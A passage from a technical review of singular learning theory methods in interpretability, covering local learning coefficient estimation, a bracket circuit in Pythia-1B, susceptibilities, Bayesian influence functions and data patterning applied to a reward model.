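$$\varphi(\theta)\propto e^{-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2}.$$

A larger $\gamma$ keeps the samples closer to the trained parameters $\theta^*$. The coefficient then describes the geometry around a network that SGD has already found, and researchers can compare it with what they know about the network's mechanism. Used this way, the coefficient doesn't predict which solution SGD will find.

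## Does measured loss geometry match known mechanisms?

The free-energy formula ranks solutions by their loss and their local learning coefficient (LLC). Researchers can't calculate the LLC exactly for most trained networks, so they estimate it by sampling parameters near the trained ones. If the geometry of the loss reflects the network's algorithm, the estimate should change when a mechanism forms, and estimates for single components should relate to what those components do.

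### Estimating the coefficient

Suppose we draw a parameter $w$ with probability proportional to $e^{-aK(w)}$, where $K$ is the excess loss and $a$ is a large number. The average of $aK$ is 1/2 if $K=w^2$ and 1/4 if $K=w^4$. These are the learning coefficients of the two losses, so we can get the coefficient from the average of $aK$ without measuring a volume.

Lau and colleagues turned this into an estimator for neural networks. They sample from a distribution that favours parameters with a low loss close to the trained parameters $\theta^*$:

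$$p(\theta)\propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient descent. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start at $\theta^*$ and record the loss.
2. Change the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_m(\theta)+\gamma(\theta-\theta^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\;\xi,$$

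where $L_m$ is the loss on a small batch of examples, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\xi$ is fresh bell-shaped noise.

3. Repeat until the loss stops rising, and discard the samples from this burn-in period.
4. Continue sampling, average the loss, subtract the starting loss and multiply by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda(\theta^*)=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb E[L_n(\theta)]-L_n(\theta^*)\big).$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. At $\beta=1$ it would sample from the ordinary posterior, restricted to the neighbourhood of $\theta^*$. Lau and colleagues use $\beta=1/\log n$ because at this value the average of $nL_n$ has the same leading terms as the free energy. This smaller $\beta$ also lets the samples spread further. With a million examples, $n\beta$ is about 72,400, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of 72.

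The localisation strength $\gamma$ works like a spring that pulls the parameters back to $\theta^*$. If the spring is too weak, the sampler can wander into a region with a lower loss than the starting point, and the estimate becomes negative, which a true learning coefficient never is. If it is too strong, it overwhelms the gradient of the loss and the samples no longer reflect the local geometry. In a direction where the excess loss is $\tfrac12\mu w^2$, the contribution to the estimate is

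$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}.$$

This is close to 1/2 for steep directions and close to 0 for flat ones, and it equals 1/4 when $\mu=\gamma/(n\beta)$. The estimate therefore roughly counts the directions steeper than a threshold that the researcher's settings determine.

In Lau and colleagues' experience, the step size matters most. If the steps are too small, the sampler doesn't spread out fully and the estimate is too low. Steps that are too large make the sampler unstable. Larger models need smaller steps, and therefore more of them.

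They checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another with no nonlinear functions in between. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had derived exact coefficients for such networks, and the estimates closely matched them in networks of up to 100 million parameters, even at solutions found by SGD.

Exact values for other networks are rarely available, so Lau and colleagues mostly compare estimates between similar networks. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. Most of these runs had a training loss of about zero, so training loss alone could not have distinguished them.

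A low coefficient does not have to mean a simple rule. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one parameter $w$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ returns its input unchanged and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 for $f_1$ and 1/16 for the table, because $w^8$ hardly changes near zero, so this model is biased towards the table. They consider the example contrived. In a real network, they suggest, parameters are more like source code than a dial that blends two ready-made functions, and the coefficient might then depend less on the architecture.

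### Polygons in a model of superposition

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network that compresses six features into two dimensions and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$ as its reconstruction of the input $x$. Only one feature is present at a time. Each column of $W$ is a feature's vector in the plane, so the weights can be drawn on paper. They proved that the gradient of the loss is zero at certain arrangements in which four, five or six of the vectors point to the corners of a regular polygon.

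They could also calculate the coefficients of several polygons exactly. The network has 18 parameters, twelve in $W$ and six in $b$. At the hexagon, rotating the whole figure doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 constrained directions, each of which contributes 1/2 to the coefficient. At the pentagon, the network ignores the sixth feature, so that feature's bias and the two entries of its vector can also vary, leaving 14 constrained directions.

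| Solution | Learning coefficient | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

According to the free-energy formula, the posterior should favour the pentagon with few examples and the hexagon with many, switching near 600. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior and found the switch between 600 and 700. The formula is exact only in the limit of unlimited data, so it could easily have failed at these sample sizes.

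SGD training also passed through the polygons. The loss stayed on a plateau near one solution, then dropped suddenly to the next, and the estimated coefficient rose at each drop. SGD moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, as the posterior does when $n$ grows. But the runs never went from pentagon to hexagon, the clearest transition in the posterior. Chen and colleagues suggest that this step may be possible but improbable. They propose that every transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior, but not the reverse. Their analysis was inconclusive for two of the transitions they saw.

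Without further tuning, the estimator incorrectly gave negative values for some of the four-cornered solutions, the most degenerate ones, but it still ranked the solutions in the right order.

### From whole models to single heads

Hoogland and colleagues used the estimator on small language models during training, and according to Lau and colleagues, it could detect transitions in how the models developed in-context learning. The estimate also followed a known change in behaviour in Carroll and colleagues' regression transformers, where the estimated coefficient was higher for the memorising solution than for the generalising one. An estimate for a whole model can show when something changes, but not which component changed.

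In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated local learning coefficients for individual attention heads by varying one head's parameters while keeping the rest of the network fixed. They used this method on a two-layer transformer without MLPs to track how the heads took on distinct roles and which kinds of data each specialised in. It also led them to a previously unidentified circuit for multigrams (patterns of several tokens), which is better evidence for the method than matching a known circuit after the fact.

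The same kind of sampling can show whether a network handles two inputs with the same weights. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) measured how the losses on many inputs varied together as the sampler changed the weights. If two tasks depend on separate weights, their losses should be uncorrelated. In a transformer trained on both addition and division modulo 97, covariances between the tasks clustered around zero, while those within each task were much larger. Adam and colleagues didn't know the network's mechanisms well enough to confirm that the two tasks used separate weights. They had also given each task its own input vocabulary to encourage separation.

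### Grokking and problem difficulty

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict how long a network takes to grok, or go from memorising to generalising. The idea comes from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on its activation energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add modulo 53, of which 168 grokked, and compared grokking time with the change in estimated free energy. The trend fitted the hypothesis, but only weakly. A second experiment, on 60 models of superposition, was inconclusive because the direction of the trend depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

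The comparison may have used the wrong energy. A chemical reaction's speed depends on the barrier between the two states, and two states can differ greatly in energy even when the barrier between them is low. Lakkapragada lists a way of estimating the barrier as future work.

The same paper tested whether the estimate grows with a problem's difficulty as theory predicts. For a linear network that passes 100 inputs through a layer of $r$ neurons, the coefficient should be $100r-0.5r^2$. The fitted curve included $87.3r-0.43r^2$, which has the right shape but is about 13% too low. For autoencoders, the estimate rose almost perfectly in line with the number of dimensions in the data, but there was no theoretical prediction to compare it with.

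The estimates for polynomials were also too low. A polynomial with $d$ adjustable coefficients is a regular model and should have a learning coefficient of $d/2$, but the estimates fell below this, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. Lakkapragada's explanation is that a narrow interval makes the model singular, because different polynomials then give the same outputs. But two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. A likelier cause is the estimator's threshold. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the term $x^{20}$ never exceeds a millionth, so changing its coefficient hardly affects the loss, and the sampler treats that direction as flat. (The highest-degree polynomials also had more coefficients than the 500 training examples could determine.)

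### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Others have applied the estimator and related methods to much larger models. Urdshals and colleagues, for example, applied them to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. But no mechanism had been independently identified at that scale to compare the geometry with. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) supplied such a mechanism for Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 144 components. Its developers released copies from 154 points in its training.

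The task was to complete nested brackets of four types. The standard algorithm keeps a stack, a list of the brackets that are still open with the latest on top. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and each closing bracket must match the top entry, which it then removes. The finished model predicted the right closing bracket in 59.5% of the places where one came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

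Ji and colleagues found the circuit without using any geometry. They ablated components, restored them one by one, and used probes and path patching to assign roles to 26 of them:

| Step of the algorithm | Components (layers counted from 0) |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | The MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 |
| Update the stack | The MLPs of layers 1–5 and three heads |
| Read the required bracket type | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
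| Map the type to a closing bracket | The MLP of layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | The MLPs of layers 13–15 |

To test these roles, they fitted 24 directions that represent the stack and removed them from the outputs of the components that write the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of 24 directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. When they kept only the directions for the variables they had named, the model retained 76% of its preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one, so the circuit explains much of the behaviour but not all of it.

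### How far the samples move

Ji and colleagues object to the way researchers usually sample such large models. Each SGLD step adds noise of standard deviation $\sqrt\epsilon$ to every weight. With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, the noise adds up to about 0.04 per weight over 160 steps if little pulls the weights back, and many weights in Pythia-1B are smaller than 0.04.

They ran SGLD with the reference software's settings on five components and the full model, at four points in training. The weights typically ended about three times their typical size away from where they started, or nearly seven times with larger steps. None of the runs ended in the region where the model still made nearly the same predictions, which Ji and colleagues define mainly by a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats from the original predictions. In at least 21 of the 24 cases, the average loss fell below its starting value,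 making the estimates negative, because the sampler was fine-tuning the model on a small set of inputs.

In a flat direction, only the spring limits how far the weights move, and their spread eventually settles at $1/\sqrt\gamma$ per weight however small the steps are. For the standard $\gamma=100$ this is 0.1, again several times the typical weight. Even if these runs were badly tuned, the smaller steps and longer runs that Lau and colleagues advise when values are negative would not remove this spread. Ji and colleagues calculate that keeping the weights close enough would take a $\gamma$ of about 700,000, at which the loss has almost no influence on the samples.

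By the estimator's formula, the average rise in loss is $\hat\lambda/(n\beta)$. The reference settings gave $n\beta=636$, so the average rise could stay within 0.02 nats only if the coefficient $\hat\lambda$ were below about 13, which is small for a single head with more than two million parameters. A much larger $n\beta$ would allow a higher coefficient but make sampling harder.

Ji and colleagues instead drew small random changes to one component at a time and kept only those inside the region. They also calculated each component's Fisher information matrix, which describes the curvature of the loss at the trained parameters. This let them compute what the estimate would be at any temperature if the loss were exactly quadratic.

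### Comparing geometry with causal effects

Ji and colleagues measured each component's causal effect as the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after ablation. At the end of training, the geometric estimate ranked the 144 components much as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.80 among the MLPs and 0.51 among the heads.

On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among the heads it was slightly negative. The comparison itself may explain some of this drop, because the natural text had only 177 places to score, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on natural text.

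The result also depended on how they scaled the random changes. The correlations of 0.64 and 0.16 come from scaling the changes to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. When they used the same absolute scale for every weight, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.56. The true learning coefficient doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, as Lau and colleagues proved, but an estimate at a fixed temperature and distance does. A researcher who doesn't already know the causal effects has no obvious way to choose between the two scalings.

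Ji and colleagues then asked whether geometry and causal effects change at the same time during training. The table gives the median correlation, across all 144 components, between the change in geometry and the change in causal effect from one checkpoint to the next. The correlations are corrected for changes in the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The last column compares each component's geometry with the model-wide median effect instead of the component's own.

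| Geometric measure | Correlation with the component's own effect | Correlation with the model-wide median effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Its correlation was positive for 97% of components, and Ji and colleagues got similar results when they remeasured 33 components on an independent set of inputs. But the trace is almost as closely related to the model-wide trend as to the component's own effect, so it is a poor guide to which components matter for brackets. The correlation was 0.56 inside the circuit and 0.49 outside it.

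At a very low temperature, the LLC estimate becomes a count of constrained directions, which is closest to what the theory means by a learning coefficient. The count is more specific to each component, but its correlation with the components' own effects was only 0.09 for the 26 circuit components, against 0.47 for the others. Ji and colleagues explain that a component in an established circuit grows more important mainly by having a stronger effect along directions that are already constrained. This growth increases the trace but not the count, since it adds no new constrained directions.

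The gain Fisher measures how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the strength of a component's output. Its correlation of 0.97 with the ablation effect is less impressive than it looks, because ablation makes a larger change of the same kind, reducing the output to zero. Once Ji and colleagues accounted for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with the ablation effect.

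### What remains beyond curvature

Lau and colleagues anticipated the worry that their estimator measures only curvature. They note that it resembles older measures of flatness, which add Gaussian noise to the weights and record the rise in loss. For small noise, such a measure reduces to half the noise variance times the sum of the curvatures. They argue that singular models are different because the posterior around a solution is not Gaussian.

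Ji and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1B by comparing the actual loss with its quadratic approximation on the same samples. For random changes of 2.5% of a weight's typical size, the two typically agreed to within 0.04%. At a low temperature, the next term in the expansion, which is fourth-order, typically made up 0.032% of the estimate. Across components, the estimate behind the 0.64 correlation had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace. Sampling inside the region therefore adds almost nothing to what the Fisher matrix already provides.

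Singular learning theory may still describe these components correctly. Flat directions already make a model singular, and if the number of constrained directions is the same throughout a neighbourhood, the theory's coefficient is half that number. The pentagon and hexagon meet this condition, so for them, too, counting directions is enough, without the more elaborate mathematics of singularities. In Pythia-1B, though, even the count is ill-defined, because the curvatures shrink gradually from large to nearly zero, without a gap. Each time Ji and colleagues lowered the threshold tenfold, the count rose about fourfold, and they found no threshold at which it settled.

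The test could also have missed some singular structure. It averages over random changes in millions of dimensions, so a few directions in which the loss rises as $w^4$ would hardly affect the result. It also covers only small changes, one model and one artificial task.

Outside the region, the standard sampler responds to more than curvature. Its estimates correlated with the fourth-power term (0.50) but not with the Fisher trace (−0.07). The fourth-power term reflects a trend shared across the model, and we can infer little from it about a component's role. But the estimates also tracked the development of one feature, the distance to the latest unmatched opening bracket, with a correlation of 0.46, higher than that of any local measure. This correlation nearly vanished for changes between neighbouring copies of the model. The estimates may therefore be useful for following slow developments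 in large models, even if they don't estimate the learning coefficient.

Redundant components are a more promising place to look for something that curvature misses. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the output is $a+b-ab$, and the parameters $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so the output is 1. Setting either parameter to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. If $u$ and $v$ are the deviations of $a$ and $b$ from 1, the squared error is $u^2v^2$, the loss whose best parameters form a cross. The Fisher matrix is zero at the centre of the cross, so it can't be used to detect that the pair matters, but the pair's learning coefficient is 1/2.

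The eight heads in layer 0 are redundant in a similar way. Partway through training, ablating all eight together lowered the model's preference for the right bracket by 2.80, while their individual effects summed to only 0.08. Changes in the heads' summed Fisher traces correlated with the summed individual effects (0.71) but not with the joint effect (0.03). Ji and colleagues also measured how pairs of components interact beyond what the Fisher matrix captures, and compared this with the part of a joint ablation's effect that single ablations don't explain. The median correlation was about 0.15 for pairs from the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs.

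## Can responses to changed data reveal and shape structure?

The estimates for Pythia-1B describe how tightly a fixed set of data constrains each component. Another way to look for structure is to change the data slightly and see how those constraints change. If an attention head helps continue repeated names, adding text with repeated names should change how freely the head's weights can vary, and should have less effect on a head that does something else. Researchers measure this effect with susceptibilities, a concept from physics.

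### From fluctuations to responses

Suppose the data come from a distribution $q$, and we replace a small share $h$ of them with data from another distribution $q'$, such as computer code:

$$q_h=(1-h)\,q+h\,q'.$$

Next we choose an observable $\phi(\theta)$, which can be any number that depends on the parameters, and write $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ for its posterior average when the data come from $q_h$. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility as the rate at which this average changes:

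$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}.$$

Measuring the derivative directly would take new samples for every shift, but samples from the original posterior are enough. Let $\Delta L(\theta)$ be the loss of $\theta$ on $q'$ minus its loss on $q$. The shift adds $h\,\Delta L(\theta)$ to the loss, so the posterior weight of $\theta$ changes by a factor of $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L(\theta)}$, which is about $1-n\beta h\,\Delta L(\theta)$ when $h$ is small. Parameters that suit the new data better than average gain probability at the expense of the others. If those parameters also tend to have a high $\phi$, the average of $\phi$ rises. After normalisation, this gives

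$$\chi=-\operatorname{Cov}[\phi,\Delta L].$$

For example, suppose there are only two parameter settings, A and B, with equal probability. The observable is 0 at A and 1 at B, so its average is 0.5. The new data raise A's loss by 0.2 and lower B's by 0.2. The covariance is −0.1, so the susceptibility is 0.1. With $n\beta=100$, the formula predicts that the average will be $0.5+10h$:

| Share of new data | Predicted average | Actual average |
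|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 1.50 | 0.98 |

The prediction is accurate for a small shift, but for a large shift it exceeds 1, which is impossible for the observable. This approximation, called linear response, is reliable only near the original data.

Physicists use the same calculation for magnets. The atoms of a paramagnet behave like tiny compass needles that heat jostles, so their total magnetisation fluctuates around zero. A weak external field makes arrangements aligned with it slightly more probable. The magnetic susceptibility, the rate at which the average magnetisation grows with the field, is proportional to the variance of the magnetisation without a field. In Baker and colleagues' version, the data shift replaces the field and the observable replaces the magnetisation.

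SGLD draws the samples near a trained network's final parameters, so the estimates are subject to that sampler's problems. The main observable is the excess loss when only one component's weights vary. Its average, multiplied by $n\beta$, is the component's estimated learning coefficient. The susceptibility thus measures how the component's complexity responds to changes in the data.

### The response matrix

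The narrowest possible shift gives more weight to a single token in its context. Averaging these per-token susceptibilities over a data set gives the response to the whole data set. Researchers collect them in a response matrix with one row per component and one column per token, and break it down by singular value decomposition:

$$\chi=\sum_\alpha \sigma_\alpha\,u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top.$$

Each $v_\alpha$ assigns a number to every token, and each $u_\alpha$ assigns a number to every component. If we shift the data along $v_\alpha$, the components respond in proportion to $u_\alpha$, with strength $\sigma_\alpha$. The decomposition therefore pairs patterns in the data with groups of components.

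Baker and colleagues applied a closely related method, principal component analysis, separately to each layer of a language model with 3 million parameters. The model has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The first pattern explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, and it was almost the same in every head. It mostly separated the starts of words from their ends.

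The second pattern explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separated the induction circuit (the induction heads and the first-layer heads that feed them) from all other heads. This split appeared in all four training runs examined. In the data, the same pattern contrasted repeated token sequences with word endings. A third pattern was more loosely connected to closing brackets.

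Earlier work had identified the induction circuit by ablation, so this result recovers a known mechanism. It is still good evidence, because the calculation was not told which heads belong together. But a researcher who didn't know about the circuit might well have ignored a pattern that explains less than 2% of the variance.

Single entries of the matrix are harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues take a value below a head's average to mean that the head promotes the token, and a value above average to mean that it suppresses it. They found almost no correlation between these values and the effects of ablating the heads on the same tokens. They conclude that susceptibilities contain information that ablation doesn't provide, but the lack of correlation also means that ablation doesn't confirm their interpretation.

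### Clusters of tokens

In a larger model, a few principal components are unlikely to capture everything of interest. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) instead grouped tokens by their whole column of the matrix. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, linked each token to those with the most similar columns, and searched for groups with many links between their members and few to other tokens. They found 510 clusters that they could interpret. One contains the left brackets that follow the name of a function, and another contains words such as "thus" and "therefore". The clusters also separate different uses of one symbol, such as asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for emphasis in formatted text.

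Their explanation starts from the data. The probabilities $q(y\mid x)$ of each next token $y$ after each context $x$ form a huge table, which also has a singular value decomposition. Its patterns, or modes, describe regularities in which tokens follow which contexts. Gordon and colleagues prove that

$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ now label modes. The number $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ says how strongly a pair of modes accounts for $y$ following $x$, and it depends only on the data. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair of modes, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore have similar susceptibilities. If the model has learned nothing about a mode, $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ should be close to zero and the mode can't separate tokens. Nobody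 can calculate the modes of real text, because that would require the full distribution, so the link between particular clusters and particular modes is a hypothesis.

Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M, a larger model. Gordon and colleagues also found that the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Agreement between such different methods is encouraging, but part of the agreement may come from the text. Sparse autoencoders can find plausible features even in random networks, and the numbers $s_{\alpha\beta}$ would be the same for any network. A stronger test would be to count how many of the 510 clusters appear in an untrained copy of the model.

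Susceptibilities can also track how a capability develops. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes a transformer that predicts the motion of 64 particles as they fall and collide in a box. The data shift gave more weight to states with strong collision forces. Early in training, this shift raised the average loss when only the attention heads' weights varied. Later it lowered that loss, and the sign changed just as the model's errors on colliding particles fell sharply. The susceptibility of the whole model showed no such change. Only the heads pass information between particles, so they had to be involved, and the result is mainly a check of the method.

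### Influence functions and the loss kernel

The observable can also be the loss on a single example. The susceptibility then says how giving more weight to one training example would affect the model's performance on another. Statisticians have long estimated this with influence functions, which use the gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$ of the two losses and the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the training loss. Up to a constant, the influence is

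$$-g_a^\top H^{-1}g_b.$$

$H$ can't be inverted because neural networks have flat directions, and in a large model it is too big to calculate directly. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses $-\operatorname{Cov}[\ell_a,\ell_b]$ instead, where $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ are the losses on the two examples. This method needs no inverse and scales to models with billions of parameters. It performed as well as the best classical methods, and it takes less compute when researchers want detailed answers about a few chosen examples.

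The two approaches are closer than they look. If the training loss is nearly quadratic and the two single-example losses are nearly linear over the sampled region, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}[\ell_a,\ell_b]\approx g_a^\top(n\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_b,$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the spring that holds the samples near the trained parameters. This is a classical influence function with a correction that makes the matrix invertible. Ji and colleagues found that the loss was almost exactly quadratic for small changes to Pythia-1B. In such a region, the Bayesian version may be easier to compute without containing much new information.

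The loss kernel is the same covariance without the minus sign. Adam and colleagues use it to study whether a network handles two inputs with the same weights, rather than which training example caused a behaviour. Besides their arithmetic transformer, they studied InceptionV1 with 10,000 photographs. A map based on the kernel separated animals from objects, and smaller regions contained dogs, birds or musical instruments. The layout broadly followed WordNet, the dictionary hierarchy that the image labels come from, although many neighbouring images were also alike in colour or texture.

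An untrained InceptionV1 showed no coherent structure, so the map depends on what the network has learned. During training, the broad division between animals and objects appeared first, followed by finer groups.

| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Component susceptibility | How a data shift changes the average excess loss from varying one component |
| Bayesian influence function | How more weight on one example changes the average loss on another |
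| Loss kernel | How far the losses on two inputs vary together as the weights change |

### Choosing data for a desired response

If the matrix predicts how a network responds to data, one can try to use it in reverse. Let $d\mu$ be the changes in several posterior averages and $dh$ the changes in the weight of each piece of data. Apart from a constant factor, linear response gives $d\mu=\chi\,dh$. Wang and Murfet choose the changes they want and solve for the data:

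$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

They call this patterning. Of the changes to the data that come closest to the target, the pseudo-inverse $\chi^\dagger$ gives the smallest. For example, if one observable has susceptibilities of 3 and 4 to two tokens, the smallest change that raises it by 1 adds 0.12 to the first token's weight and 0.16 to the second's.

The singular value decomposition shows which targets are practical. A response along $u_\alpha$ requires changing the data by $v_\alpha/\sigma_\alpha$. A weakly coupled group of components therefore requires a large change in the data, for which linear response is least reliable. No reweighting of the available data can achieve a target perpendicular to every $u_\alpha$.

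### Controlling the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first applied patterning to the 3-million-parameter model. They targeted the second pattern in its response matrix, so the solution was to reweight tokens by their score on that pattern. They multiplied the loss on tokens with strongly negative scores, which were mainly repeated sequences, by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with positive scores kept their normal weight, and tokens with slightly negative scores received intermediate weights. They trained four new models with each setting.

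With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier than usual, and a weight of 4 also made them stronger. Models trained with the normal weight typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three. Setting the weight to 0 also changed how the models responded to other patterns, such as numbers and word endings, and gave the highest loss on the original data.

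Unsurprisingly, a model fails to learn to continue repeated sequences when training ignores its errors on them. A short program can find such sequences in the text without susceptibilities, but none of the four settings used such a rule. The result therefore shows that the second pattern identifies data the circuit needs, but not that patterning selects those data better than a simple search would. Calculating enough susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

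### Choosing between two bracket rules

It is harder to steer a network between two rules that both fit all of its training data. Wang and Murfet tried this with Li and colleagues' bracket strings, where a network can count brackets or check their nesting. They calculated the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 of the original networks. Then they looked for strings that affected the learning coefficient differently in the three networks closest to the nesting rule than in the three closest to the counting rule.

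Two types of string stood out:

- An "almost nested" string is correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(()())))`.
- An "almost equal" string has two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and its running count is below zero for at least as many steps as it is above, as in `))()()()`.

Both types are false under either rule, so adding them doesn't reveal which rule is intended. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of each, replaced some of the other false strings with them, and trained 100 networks on each version. A counting network scores 0 in the table and a nesting network scores 1, as in Li and colleagues' test.

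| Training data | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

The almost-nested strings are the ones mentioned earlier that led all 100 networks to count. The almost-equal strings had a weaker, opposite effect. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference in strength to almost-nested strings being much less common in random data, so that adding them changes more.

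The learning coefficients changed as predicted for the almost-nested strings, but not for the almost-equal ones. The almost-equal strings were predicted to raise the coefficient of counting networks, but the estimates fell for all networks, and far more for those that check nesting. This still favoured nesting over counting, so training moved in the desired direction, though not for the reason the calculation had given. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for linear response to apply.

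The two example strings suggest a simpler explanation. Both have three opening and five closing brackets, so they are about equally difficult for a network that counts. The almost-nested string breaks the nesting rule at only its last two positions, whereas the almost-equal string breaks it at all eight. The first kind of string should therefore be hard for a network that detects violations, and the second kind easy. Someone could have built similar data sets by counting violations, without sampling from a posterior. However, this explanation comes after the result and would need its own test.

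### A test on a reward model

The first application to a practical problem came in September, when Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) worked on a reward model in *Patterning in Practice*. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a language model on the scores. Reward models often favour long and elaborately formatted answers. The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about 9 billion parameters, on about 75,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

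They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a set of similar pairs in which the style of the answers varies. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy part, and the worse answer has it in the hard part. They aimed to raise the loss on the easy part and lower it on the hard part. After retraining with the new weights, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard part and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy part. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the score on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points.

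As a serious side effect, accuracy fell by 44.1 points on the easy pairs in which the better response answers a harmless request that looks alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues found that patterning had given low or negative weights to many of the 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer beat a short refusal. When they reset those weights to 1, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the improvement on the hard part remained. Being able to inspect the weights like this is a practical advantage of working on the data.

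The weights also improved other models' accuracy on the hard part without any new susceptibilities. The gain was 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Reusing the weights within a model family would save compute, since the susceptibilities alone took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

However, this experiment provides little evidence about internal structure, because its observables were losses on a benchmark rather than measures of heads or circuits. The researchers note that the method can be read as data selection with Bayesian influence functions. The experiment also operated far outside the range of linear response. The formula required changes in loss about as large as the losses themselves, and 5.3% of the weights were negative, so the researchers swapped the better and worse answers in those cases. They tuned the target and the strength by trial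 and error, and regard linear response as giving only the direction of the change.

### Retraining and simpler alternatives

All these experiments take derivatives at a fully trained network, then use them to train new networks from scratch. A susceptibility describes the posterior near one network, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it predicts what training will do elsewhere. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* points out that the framework doesn't test whether a response is reproducible when training continues.

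The same paper reports such a test for a different kind of change. The experiment tripled the weight decay for 200 steps in transformers learning modular addition, with several repeats from each checkpoint using different batches of data. After 500 steps, the response varied much less between repeats than between checkpoints. A similar experiment with data shifts could check susceptibilities directly against training.

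Whether patterning is worth the effort also depends on how well easier methods do. On the reward model, weights based only on answer length did far worse. They overcorrected so much that accuracy became higher on the hard part than on the easy part, and they reduced performance on the separate benchmark more than patterning did. SteerRM is a stronger competitor. It suppresses formatting features from sparse autoencoders and needs no retraining. Its best result was a gain of 13.2 points on the hard part, close to patterning's 14.2, though on a different reward model.

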